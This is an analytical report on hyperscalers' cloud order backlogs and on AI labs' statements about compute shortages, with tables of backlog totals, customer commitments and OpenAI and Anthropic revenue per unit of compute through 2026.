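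Backlog is firmer evidence than a remark on a call, because companies report it in their filings. But it measures what customers have promised to buy, and a customer can sign a contract with a provider that has plenty of spare machines. Suppose a retailer signs a three-year contract for $100 million of computing a year. The backlog rises by $300 million that day, whether the provider has a waiting list or idle machines. If the retailer signs for six years instead, the backlog rises by $600 million, although the retailer will use no more machines in any one year.

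### What backlog includes

Backlog counts only signed contracts, including any part customers have paid for in advance. It leaves out pay-as-you-go customers, who can stop at any time, and anyone who has shown interest but signed nothing.

Order backlogs count only signed contracts, so they leave out most customers on a waiting list. If a start-up asks Azure for 500 GPUs and gets none, Microsoft's backlog doesn't change. But if an AI lab signs a contract that starts in 2028, the backlog includes its full value.

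Backlog can also understate what committed customers will buy. Alphabet said in April 2026 that Google Cloud's customers had outpaced their initial commitments by 45%. If a customer commits to $100 million and uses $145 million, the extra $45 million never appears in the backlog.

The companies count backlog somewhat differently. Amazon includes only contracts with original terms of more than a year, and Google includes TPU systems it will sell outright. Microsoft's total covers all its commercial products. Hood said in January 2026 that many of the contracts in it were three-year deals for office and business software, which have little to do with scarce GPUs.

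Apart from cancellations and exchange rates, a company's backlog changes in a simple way:

closing backlog = opening backlog + new contracts − revenue earned from existing contracts

When a provider opens a data centre for customers who have already signed contracts, it works through its backlog faster. New capacity can therefore make backlog fall even if demand is as strong as before.

### The totals since mid-2025

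Google Cloud's backlog grew from $155 billion at the end of September 2025 (Constellation Research, *Google Cloud Q3 revenue surges 34% as backlog hits $155 billion*) to $561 billion a year later (王, 2026, *谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon深夜屠榜！新季度云收入大涨103%，订单堆到3.7万亿*, reporting from the company's October call). The table gives totals in billions of dollars. Oracle's quarters end a month earlier than the others'.

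| Company | June 2025 | September 2025 | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 368 | 392 | 625 | – | 678 | 677 |
| Oracle | 138 | 455 | 523 | 553 | – | 664 |
| AWS | 195 | 200 | 244 | – | – | 578 |
| Google Cloud | 106 | 155 | 240 | 462 | 514 | 561 |

The latest backlog figures add up to about $2.5 trillion, roughly three times the total in mid-2025. Much of the increase came from a few single-quarter jumps: $317 billion at Oracle, $233 billion at Microsoft and $222 billion at Google Cloud. Jumps this large suggest a few enormous contracts, since thousands of banks and retailers would not all double their orders in the same quarter.

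Backlogs also depend on the length of contracts. Microsoft's backlog grew by 110% in the year to December 2025, but the part due within twelve months grew by only 39%, while the part due later grew by 156%. The average remaining length of its contracts had risen from about two years to two and a half in a single quarter, mostly because of OpenAI.

### How much growth the schedules imply

Companies also say roughly when they expect to turn their backlog into revenue. The third column shows each backlog divided by four times the company's cloud revenue in the latest quarter.

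| Company | Latest backlog | Years of current cloud revenue | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $677 billion | 2.6 | About 30% within 12 months, as of June 2026 |
| AWS | $578 billion | 3.1 | No schedule |
| Google Cloud | $561 billion | 4.6 | More than half within 24 months |
| Oracle | $664 billion | 14.3 | About half within 36 months |

In July 2026 Microsoft expected to earn about $203 billion from its backlog over the following year. That is less than the $214 billion its cloud products had brought in over the year just ended, so existing contracts alone would not produce any growth. But Microsoft also earns a lot each year from sales that were not in the backlog when the year began. It said the amount due within twelve months had risen by 37%, which means that amount was about $148 billion in mid-2025. The other $66 billion or so of cloud revenue in the year to mid-2026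 came from renewals, new contracts and pay-as-you-go use.

If those other sales bring in $66 billion again, Microsoft's cloud revenue will grow 26% to about $269 billion. If they grow as fast as contracted revenue, cloud revenue will grow 37%. The estimate is rough because the backlog includes some products that Microsoft does not count as cloud, but the 30% growth in July to September 2026 falls within this range.

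Google's schedule is consistent with a wider range of growth rates. Half of $561 billion is about $280 billion, or an average of $35 billion a quarter over two years, compared with revenue of $30.7 billion in the latest quarter. If Google Cloud sold nothing else, its revenue would need to grow by only about 12% a year. If existing contracts supply about 70% of its revenue, as they did at Microsoft, its revenue would have to grow by about 50% a year.

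Oracle has promised the most relative to its size. To earn $332 billion over three years, its cloud business would have to grow by about 62% a year, the rate it achieved in June to August 2026. If Oracle keeps adding 850 megawatts a quarter and each gigawatt earns $10 billion a year, it will earn roughly $300 billion over the three years. To reach $332 billion, it would need to build somewhat faster than it does now, even if every customer pays on time.

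Oracle's future revenue therefore depends heavily on construction, because customers have already signed for capacity that does not exist yet. It is less clear that they wanted the capacity sooner. A lab that signs in 2026 for machines in 2028 may be unable to get them earlier, or it may be reserving them for a model it has not designed, and the contract adds the same amount to the backlog in both cases.

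The same uncertainty applies to Amazon. Jassy said in October 2026 that he could see deals for hundreds of megawatts, and even gigawatts, into 2029 (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). These deals show that large customers expect to need a lot of computing in 2029. Jassy made a more direct claim of a current shortage when he said that customers were "gobbling up" capacity almost as fast as Amazon could install it. Amazon also warns in its filings that when it earns the revenue depends on customers' use, and that it can earn revenue after a contract's original end date.

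### Who placed the orders

OpenAI accounted for about 45% (about $281 billion) of Microsoft's backlog at the end of 2025. On the January 2026 call, Brent Thill of Jefferies asked Hood how durable those orders were. She replied that she would have asked a different question, and discussed the other 55% of the backlog. That portion was roughly $350 billion, came from customers in many industries and countries, was larger than most competitors' entire backlogs, and had grown by 28%. She called OpenAI a great partner but did not say how it would pay for its orders.

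Without OpenAI, Microsoft's backlog rose 28%, from about $269 billion to $344 billion. That growth includes Anthropic's November 2025 commitment to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, which Microsoft named as one source of its new orders. Without that commitment as well, the backlog rose 17%, to about $314 billion. This is still healthy growth for such a large base, but it is about the same as the growth of Microsoft's total revenue and far below that of Azure.

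OpenAI's share has probably fallen since then, though Microsoft did not publish a new figure. The rest of the backlog grew by 25% in the year to June 2026. Microsoft's January figures imply that OpenAI's contracts were worth only $25 billion to $30 billion at the end of 2024. If they were worth about the same in mid-2025, the rest of the backlog grew from roughly $340 billion to $425 billion, which leaves about $250 billion, or 37% of the total, for OpenAI.

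The other hyperscalers do not regularly publish customers' shares, but some of the contracts are public.

| Provider | Customer | Commitment | Approximate share of backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | $281 billion | 45% in December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | At least $44.9 billion | 7% of the latest total |
| Oracle | OpenAI | $300 billion | 66% in August 2025 |
| AWS | OpenAI | $138 billion | 24% of the latest total |
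| AWS | Anthropic | At least $110 billion | 19% of the latest total |

The Oracle figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report of September 2025. OpenAI's commitment to AWS combines a $38 billion contract from November 2025 with a $100 billion extension from February 2026. The AWS shares and Anthropic's share at Microsoft are upper estimates because they assume the whole commitment was in the backlog and the customer had used none of it.

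Google has not said how much of its backlog comes from Anthropic. The $222 billion increase in January to March 2026 would have taken more than 200 contracts of $1 billion each, but Alphabet said only that it had signed "multiple" deals above that size. Google did sign more $1 billion contracts in the first nine months of 2025 than in the previous two years combined, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), but one or two customers probably still account for most of the increase. Anthropic is the most likely one, because it agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million TPUs.

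Even excluding any contracts with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may account for about a third of the four companies' combined backlog. If either ran into trouble, several hyperscalers would lose orders at the same time.

In July 2026 Microsoft said that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue over the previous year had come from customers other than frontier model companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It also said that these other customers accounted for all of the growth in its order backlog from April to June.

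But Microsoft's cloud revenue includes office software. The labs' share was a little over $21 billion, which would be about a fifth of Azure's revenue if they spent it all on Azure. This is compatible with Stifel's estimate that OpenAI produced about half of Azure's growth, since a customer that was small a year ago can account for much of the growth but only a modest part of the total. Microsoft would survive losing the labs, but Azure would grow much more slowly.

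### When providers invest in their customers

Some of the largest customers buy computing partly with money from the companies that sell it to them. Suppose a provider invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on computing that costs the provider $6 billion to supply. The provider reports $10 billion of revenue and $4 billion of profit. Its cash falls by $6 billion, and it owns shares in the lab.

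If the shares are worth $10 billion, the provider has made a good deal. If they turn out to be worthless, it has given away $6 billion of computing, and the lab cannot buy more unless someone else pays. In the meantime, the lab uses the machines, so other customers may have to wait. That shortage would be real, but the provider would have funded part of the demand that caused it.

As with Amazon and Anthropic, the investments are usually much smaller than the orders. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, a sixth of what Anthropic promised to spend on Azure. Amazon's February 2026 agreement with OpenAI is closer to the worrying case, because Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion, more than a third of OpenAI's total commitment to AWS. Even so, both labs have to find most of the money elsewhere.

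Google is exposed in less obvious ways. It owns a minority stake in Crux AI, a joint venture. Rijo found in the October 2026 filing that Crux AI's contract makes up $16.8 billion of Alphabet's backlog, which is only about 3% of the total. Alphabet has also guaranteed $98.5 billion of other companies' payments for data centres and the equipment that powers them. If the tenants of those data centres fail to pay, Alphabet may have to. If a tenant is also a Google customer, Google could lose that customer's orders and have to pay its bills as well.

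Shares in AI companies have also made the hyperscalers' profits less stable. Alphabet reported $37.7 billion of other income in January to March 2026, mostly from paper gains on private companies. From July to September it had $8.66 billion of net losses on holdings in companies such as Anthropic and SpaceX, according to *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss* (Wheatley, 2026). A lab whose value collapses would probably also struggle to pay for its computing, so a provider could lose money on its shares in the lab and on its backlog at the same time.

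The labs' ability to pay depends on how quickly they grow. OpenAI's contract with Oracle averages about $60 billion a year over roughly five years, while OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025. Accounting rules let a company count a contract in its backlog only if it will probably collect the money, and Microsoft subtracts reserves from the backlog it reports. Both practices offer some protection, but they rely on the provider's own judgement of whether a customer will pay, and the provider may own shares in that customer.

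In January Hood cited Microsoft's long GPU contracts as protection against being left with unwanted machines. The contracts protect Microsoft if a customer needs less computing, but they offer much less protection if the customer cannot pay.

### Inflated orders

A shortage can inflate orders, as Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang described in *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997). When a product is scarce, suppliers often divide it in proportion to what customers order, so customers order more than they need. Some also place the same order with several suppliers, buy from the first that can deliver, and cancel the rest.

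Suppose a supplier has 100 units, which it divides in proportion to orders, and two customers each need 60. If both order 60, each gets 50. If one orders 90 instead, it gets the 60 it needs and the other gets 40. If the second customer responds by ordering 90 too, each gets 50 again, but the supplier now has orders for 180 units when real demand is 120. If it expands output to 180, a third will go unsold.

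In 2000 parts were scarce and customers of the network-equipment maker Cisco waited months for its products, so many ordered more than they needed or ordered from several makers. Cisco treated these orders as real demand and committed to buying large quantities of parts. When the telecoms boom ended, customers cancelled orders. Cisco's sales, which had been growing by more than 50% a year, fell by 30% from one quarter to the next in early 2001, and the company wrote off about $2.25 billion of inventory. It had also lent some young telecoms companies the money to buy its equipment, and several of them failed.

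Cloud backlogs should be less prone to duplicate orders, because they contain binding contracts. Cisco's customers could cancel at little cost, but a lab that signs with Oracle, Microsoft and AWS for the same work owes money to all three. Few customers would reserve three times the computing they need on those terms. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang recommended stricter cancellation terms as a remedy.

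A backlog can overstate demand even when the contracts are binding. In a shortage, providers favour customers who commit for longer, so a company that wants 1,000 GPUs for one year may sign for four years. At $3.40 an hour per GPU, that raises the provider's backlog from about $30 million to $119 million, although the customer needs no more GPUs today. A customer with too much capacity can later sublet it, as some start-ups were trying to do in November 2026, and it then competes with the provider for new customers.

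The reliability of a contract also depends on the provider's willingness to enforce it. If OpenAI could not pay Microsoft in full, Microsoft would probably rather spread the payments over more years than bankrupt a company in which it owns a large stake. Microsoft's backlog might then stay the same while the revenue arrived later.

The hyperscalers' orders from their own suppliers are the closer parallel with Cisco. According to Rijo, Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments in October 2026, plus $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that had not started. Its revenue backlog was $567.7 billion. The purchase commitments also cover things unrelated to cloud computing, such as video rights, and revenue from Search and YouTube will pay for part of them. But if a large customer defaulted, Alphabet would still owe its suppliers.

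Hyperscalers are better protected than Cisco was in at least one way, because they can use unwanted machines themselves. Hood made this point in July 2026 when Moerdler asked about overbuilding. Nadella added that everyone in the industry was reading about 1873, when a railway boom ended in a financial panic, and that a broad mix of customers was part of the answer. Copilot could certainly use some spare GPUs during a shortage, but it is much less likely that Microsoft's own products could use everything OpenAI has ordered.

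### Microsoft's flat backlog

Microsoft's backlog was almost unchanged over the quarter, at $678 billion at the end of June 2026 and $677 billion at the end of September. The annual comparison doesn't show this because the backlog was still 73% larger than a year earlier, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft Posts 19% Revenue Growth as Azure Expands 48%* (2026) noted.

Microsoft's backlog stayed flat because new contracts roughly replaced the revenue it earned from existing ones. If it earned the $203 billion due over the year at an even pace, about $51 billion left the backlog in the quarter, so it must have signed contracts worth roughly $50 billion. The same method gives about $61 billion for July to September 2025. New orders may therefore have fallen by nearly a fifth, although the earlier quarter included large commitments from OpenAI.

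The time of year may explain part of the weakness. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, and its sales staff try to close as many contracts as they can before then. In 2024 the backlog fell from $269 billion to $259 billion between June and September, but Azure still grew 33% that quarter.

OpenAI is another likely reason. The frontier labs bought just over $21 billion of Microsoft's cloud services in the year to June 2026, so OpenAI may well have used up $5 billion or more of its commitments in the following three months. If OpenAI made no new commitments, the rest of the backlog grew by about that much.

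Microsoft may also have chosen to sign fewer or smaller contracts. A provider with little capacity left to promise for 2027 has to offer late start dates, and Nadella has said that Microsoft turns down large deals at the wrong price. A shortage could therefore keep the backlog down, but so could weaker demand for long contracts or customers' reluctance to commit to high prices for years. These explanations can't be told apart from the backlog totals alone.

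Azure grew 48% in the same quarter, which makes a sudden collapse in demand unlikely. That growth is weak evidence about new orders, though, because much of the revenue came from contracts signed earlier. Google Cloud shows a milder version of the same pattern. Its revenue grew 82% in April to June 2026, according to Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, and 103% in the next quarter, while its backlog rose only 11% and then 9% quarter over quarter. Both companies are now delivering capacity faster relative to their new orders than they were around the turn of the year.

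When Microsoft next reports, the part of its backlog due within twelve months will be a better guide than the total. If the total is still $677 billion at the end of December 2026, its annual growth will drop from 73% to 8%, only because the year-earlier figure will include OpenAI's largest contract. A fall in the amount due within twelve months would be more worrying, because Microsoft would have less contracted business for the data centres it is about to open.

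## What AI labs say about compute and their own revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic placed many of the largest orders in those backlogs. They rent machines from cloud providers and sell the AI models that run on them, so a shortage of machines can cost them revenue too.

### What the labs have said

OpenAI has complained of shortages since 2023, mostly in posts and interviews by its chief executive, Sam Altman. Anthropic's clearest statements date from 2026.

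| Date | Lab | What it said | What the shortage affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | OpenAI | Usage had exceeded capacity, so it paused new sign-ups for ChatGPT Plus | Paid subscriptions |
| February 2025 | OpenAI | It was out of GPUs and had to release GPT-4.5 in stages | A launch |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Demand for its new image generator was overwhelming its GPUs | Usage, and the launch for free users |
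| August 2025 | OpenAI | It had better models but lacked the capacity to offer them | Launches |
| November 2025 | OpenAI | It was limiting use and holding back features and models | Usage and launches |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | More compute would have sped up adoption and revenue | Revenue |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Rapid growth had made its service less reliable at peak hours | Usage |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | It had planned for tenfold growth a year and was growing at an 80-fold rate | Usage |
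| October 2026 | Anthropic | Its business depends on getting more and more compute | Future revenue |

The first episode is the clearest case of lost revenue, because OpenAI turned away people who wanted to pay $20 a month for about a month. Most of the later episodes delayed products or affected free users. A delay may cost a lab little revenue if customers keep paying for the old product.

OpenAI's chief financial officer made a broader claim in January 2026. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) wrote that more compute between 2023 and 2025 would have brought in customers and revenue faster, but she gave no amount. She also wrote that capacity sometimes runs ahead of usage, and at those times extra machines would have earned nothing at first.

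Anthropic's October 2026 statement comes from the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing, which Forlini (2026) describes in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. The statement is a risk warning, like Microsoft's July 2023 warning about GPUs, and does not mean that Anthropic had lost sales.

### OpenAI's revenue per gigawatt

Friar supported her claim with three years of figures. The revenue in the table is annualised (roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve). The last column shows this revenue divided by compute.

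| End of year | Compute | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | About 1.9 gigawatts | More than $20 billion | About $10.5 billion |

The ratio may have been less steady than it looks, because the 2023 figure of 0.2 gigawatts is rounded. The actual figure could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25, which would put that year's ratio between $8 billion and $13 billion per gigawatt.

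The two columns may also cover slightly different things. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's gigawatt figures probably leave out the machines Microsoft used to sell OpenAI's models to its own customers, but OpenAI received 20% of the revenue from those sales until 2026.

A rough check is to divide OpenAI's 2025 revenue by its average capacity that year. Revenue was $13.07 billion, according to leaked accounts summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Capacity averaged 1.25 gigawatts if it grew evenly from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, which again gives about $10.5 billion per gigawatt.

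OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing that year, or about $13 billion per gigawatt using the same average. This was more than it earned from that computing, so at those rates another gigawatt would have raised both its revenue and its losses.

OpenAI's revenue per gigawatt had probably risen by the summer of 2026. The research firm Sacra puts OpenAI's revenue at $6.7 billion for April to June, or about $27 billion annualised, and at $40 billion annualised in July. If revenue per gigawatt had stayed at $10.5 billion, OpenAI would have needed 2.6 gigawatts in the spring and 3.8 in July. OpenAI is unlikely to have added 1.2 gigawatts that quickly, since Microsoft adds only about one gigawatt a quarter for all its customers and products.

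### Why the ratio could stay steady

Friar wrote that OpenAI's revenue "directly tracks available compute". If customers are always waiting for capacity, a lab that triples its compute can triple its revenue, and revenue per gigawatt stays the same.

The ratio of revenue to compute would also stay the same if OpenAI rented compute in proportion to its sales, much as a cloud provider's capacity and revenue rise together when it builds to match demand. A lab that always left a fifth of its machines idle could report the same steady ratio without ever running short of compute.

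Taken literally, this second account does not fit OpenAI in 2025, when it spent more on computing than it received in revenue. But investors covered the difference, and presumably lent or invested more because sales were growing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest labs' building plans cost far more than their current profits. Friar herself wrote that OpenAI commits money in stages, in response to signs of demand.

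Better models could also have raised both compute and revenue, and the two would then grow together even if neither caused the other. A model that can write working software attracts paying customers and helps persuade investors to pay for more machines.

Friar's post contains all of these accounts. She describes a "flywheel" in which compute improves research, research improves products, products bring in revenue, and revenue pays for more compute. This is a sensible description of OpenAI's business, but it weakens her use of the figures as evidence that compute came first, and three annual figures are too few to establish the order.

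### Anthropic before and after its new capacity

Anthropic offers a better test, because its revenue is public by quarter and it announced when a large block of capacity would arrive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the revenue figures. The computing costs come from Forlini, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) and *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). The figures for January to March are the half-year totals minus those for April to June.

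| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Computing costs | Revenue per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | – | $3.3 billion | $1.41 |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | $5.6 billion | $2.06 |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in early April. In late March the company tightened subscribers' usage limits at busy times of day. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later blamed its compute difficulties on this growth.

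On 6 May Anthropic said it would rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. This would provide more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 GPUs within the month, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. The same day, Anthropic doubled subscribers' five-hour usage limits for Claude Code, its programming tool, removed the peak-hour restrictions, and raised the limits for developers who pay by use. Amodei said the deal was meant to raise subscribers' limits, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026).

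A week later, Anthropic also temporarily raised the weekly limits by 50%. This mattered to heavy users because a higher five-hour limit alone would only let them reach the weekly limit sooner.

The usage limits rose almost as soon as capacity did, which is good evidence that capacity had been holding down usage. The effect on revenue is much harder to see. At $10 billion per gigawatt a year, 300 megawatts would bring in about $0.75 billion in a full quarter, but Anthropic's revenue rose by $6.8 billion between the first quarter and the second. Much of that rise was under way before the deal. At its early April rate, Anthropic would have earned about $7.5 billion in the second quarter without further growth.

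Anthropic grew fastest when it was shortest of compute. It probably did this partly by giving scarce machines to the customers who paid most for them. Kahn (2026) found in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of the company's revenue from January to June came from businesses that pay by use.

Anthropic's revenue per gigawatt must have risen sharply. OpenAI estimated in a memo to investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which implies about $6.4 billion of annualised revenue per gigawatt. At that ratio, Anthropic would have needed more than 7 gigawatts to produce its April to June revenue. Even if it had 3.5 gigawatts by then, which seems generous given the deals it had announced, its revenue per gigawatt would have doubled. A lab's existing machines evidently do not set a firm limit on its sales.

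Anthropic had the SpaceX machines for the whole July to September quarter, and its computing costs rose by 77%. Its revenue growth still fell from 144% to 47%, which suggests that compute was not the only thing holding it back. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mostly to customers. Some disliked Anthropic's recent Opus models, some worried about how it retained data from its Fable model, and OpenAI had released a strong competitor. Summer may also be a slow season.

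Part of the apparent decline in revenue per dollar spent on compute reflects higher prices. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of its compute that quarter under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than long-term ones. If they cost 50% more, and Anthropic bought none that way in the previous quarter, the amount of compute it received would have grown by about 47%, as much as its revenue did. The slowdown is therefore consistent with Anthropic using all the compute it bought, but also with it being able to sell a little more if its models had been more popular.

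On 29 August, Anthropic announced that a permanent 25% increase in weekly limits would replace the temporary 50% increase from 14 September. The software blogger paddo (2026) pointed out in *The Raise That Is a Cut* that subscribers had had the temporary limits for four months, so most of them experienced the change as a 17% cut. Anthropic would have had little reason to do this if it had machines to spare, but renting half its compute at high short-term prices gave it a very good one.

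Prices are weaker evidence of a shortage. In November 2025 Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by two thirds. A company that could not serve its existing customers would not normally do this unless the new version needed much less compute.

### Serving customers or training new models

A lab earns money from machines that answer customers' requests, but machines that train new models bring in nothing right away. The table uses estimates from Epoch AI, Sacra, Kahn and EconoTimes to divide computing costs between these two uses.

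| Lab and period | Serving customers | Research and training | Share for serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $8.4 billion | About $8 billion | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $2.7 billion | $4.1 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | $2.4 billion | Up to $6.5 billion | About 27% |

The last row is the least certain. Kahn reports $9.7 billion of computing costs for research in those six months. That is more than Anthropic's entire computing bill of $8.9 billion, so the $9.7 billion must include other research costs such as salaries. The $6.5 billion is the computing bill minus the cost of serving customers, and it may include computing for free users and other purposes.

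Anthropic's revenue in that half-year was 14 times as high as a year earlier, while the cost of serving customers rose by 135%. It took in nearly $7 of revenue for every dollar it spent on serving them. If customers were waiting for capacity, Anthropic therefore gave up a lot of revenue by spending on research. Moving a tenth of the $6.5 billion from research to serving customers would have increased the capacity for serving them by about 27%. If customers had bought all the added capacity at the average rate, revenue would have been $4.4 billion higher.

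That is an upper limit, and probably far too high, because customers who were already getting most of what they wanted would not have bought another 27% at full price. But even a quarter of that limit would exceed $1 billion, and Anthropic could have pursued it without renting more machines.

Anthropic had reasons to keep compute for research instead of selling it to customers. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI helps to build better AI, which takes a lot of research compute. A lab that stopped training would earn more for a few months and then lose customers to newer models. By continuing to train, the lab gives up revenue now in exchange for revenue later, as Google does when it reserves machines for Google DeepMind.

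A lab may always be short of compute, even when it can serve every paying customer, because its researchers can nearly always use more GPUs. When Altman or Amodei mentions a shortage, it therefore matters whether customers or researchers are waiting for compute.

In August 2025, after the launch of GPT-5, Altman published the order in which OpenAI would allocate capacity over the following months. Paying ChatGPT users came first, followed by developers and businesses up to the capacity OpenAI had already promised them. Improvements for free users came third, and new demand from developers came last. Altman said OpenAI could support about 30% more growth from developers at the time, so it was not yet refusing them. If demand had grown beyond that, OpenAI would have put improvements for free users ahead of new paying developers.

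### Subscribers and free users

Demand under a fixed-price subscription is hard to interpret because extra requests cost the subscriber nothing. Suppose a subscriber pays $100 a month and each task costs the lab 50 cents of computing. With a cap of 100 tasks, the lab spends $50 and keeps $50. If the lab gets more machines and raises the cap to 400 tasks, the subscriber may use all 400. The lab then spends $200 and still receives $100.

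The lab in this example lost no revenue by making the subscriber wait for capacity. A cap reduces revenue only if it makes subscribers cancel, discourages others from joining or stops subscribers from paying for extra use. When Anthropic introduced weekly limits in the summer of 2025, it said that one person on its $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of its models. That person would almost certainly not have bought the same amount at full price.

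Limits on developers and businesses that pay by use are much better evidence of forgone revenue than limits on subscribers, because each refused request is a lost sale. Anthropic raised both kinds of limit in May 2026. Most of the publicity was about the subscriber limits, but the developer limits probably mattered more to its revenue.

Usage caps can also expose AI labs to lawsuits. In November 2026, *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a US judge had let part of a lawsuit against Anthropic proceed. The customers who sued say Anthropic misled them by advertising "5x or 20x more usage" on its most expensive personal plans.

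Free users bring in even less per request. In late 2025, only about 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users paid for it. OpenAI has since added advertising, but Sacra estimates that ads were bringing in $1 billion a year as of August 2026, a small fraction of the company's sales. The rush to make images in March 2025 did cause a shortage of GPUs, but much of the demand came from free users.

However, OpenAI pays Microsoft or Oracle the same for a GPU whether it serves a large bank or a student with a free account. More capacity for free users could therefore raise Azure's revenue while adding almost nothing to OpenAI's, and OpenAI would need investors willing to cover the difference.

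### How independent the labs' evidence is

If Anthropic asks Amazon for a gigawatt of compute and receives half, Amazon can say that demand exceeds supply and Anthropic can say that it lacks compute. Both statements describe the same shortage, so they count as one piece of evidence.

AI labs' finances are also closely connected to those of their cloud suppliers. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic's suppliers own shares in the company and also receive part of its revenue. When a customer uses Anthropic's models through Amazon's or Google's cloud, Anthropic counts the whole payment as its own revenue and passes part of it to the cloud provider, Epoch AI found. The cloud providers' portion came to about $360 million in 2025, or 8% of Anthropic's revenue.

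The labs also have their own reasons to stress a shortage. When Friar wrote her post, OpenAI had spent months answering questions about how it would pay for roughly $1.4 trillion of planned computing, and the claim that each gigawatt brings in about $10 billion gave the company a convenient answer.

In other respects the labs' interests differ from their suppliers'. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and might "prioritize their own compute needs". A cloud provider is unlikely to want its largest customers to worry about that. The warning also carries more legal risk than a remark on an earnings call, because the 1995 law that protects companies' forecasts does not cover initial public offerings.

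Both labs now buy from several clouds. OpenAI relied on Microsoft alone three years before Friar's post, and Epoch AI lists Oracle and CoreWeave among OpenAI's main suppliers in 2026. Anthropic has deals with all three of its large investors, with SpaceX and with neoclouds such as Nscale. Using several suppliers can lower prices and protect a lab against breakdowns, so it does not prove a shortage. Renting from SpaceX is harder to explain that way, because SpaceX has a competing AI lab. Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

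Anthropic's most convincing evidence that it was short of compute is the $5.0 billion it spent on short-term computing. It cited the high price of that computing as a main reason for its $567 million operating loss from July to September. A company that only wanted to appear short of compute could have spent far less. The spending shows that Anthropic badly wanted more machines that summer, though it may have wanted many of them for research.

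We can infer little about other customers from this evidence. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading labs together probably used less than half. Other customers, such as a bank waiting for GPUs on Azure, might benefit if OpenAI needed fewer of them.

The labs have also committed to spend far more than their own customers have committed to buy from them. As of November 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, according to Rijo, nearly all of it on computing and some of it over as long as two decades. Its customers had contracted to buy only about $10.8 billion of its services as of June, Kahn reports, and many of them can reduce their use with little or no notice. If they did, Anthropic would still owe the cloud providers, so the providers' revenue could hold up for some time after demand for Anthropic's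 services had weakened.
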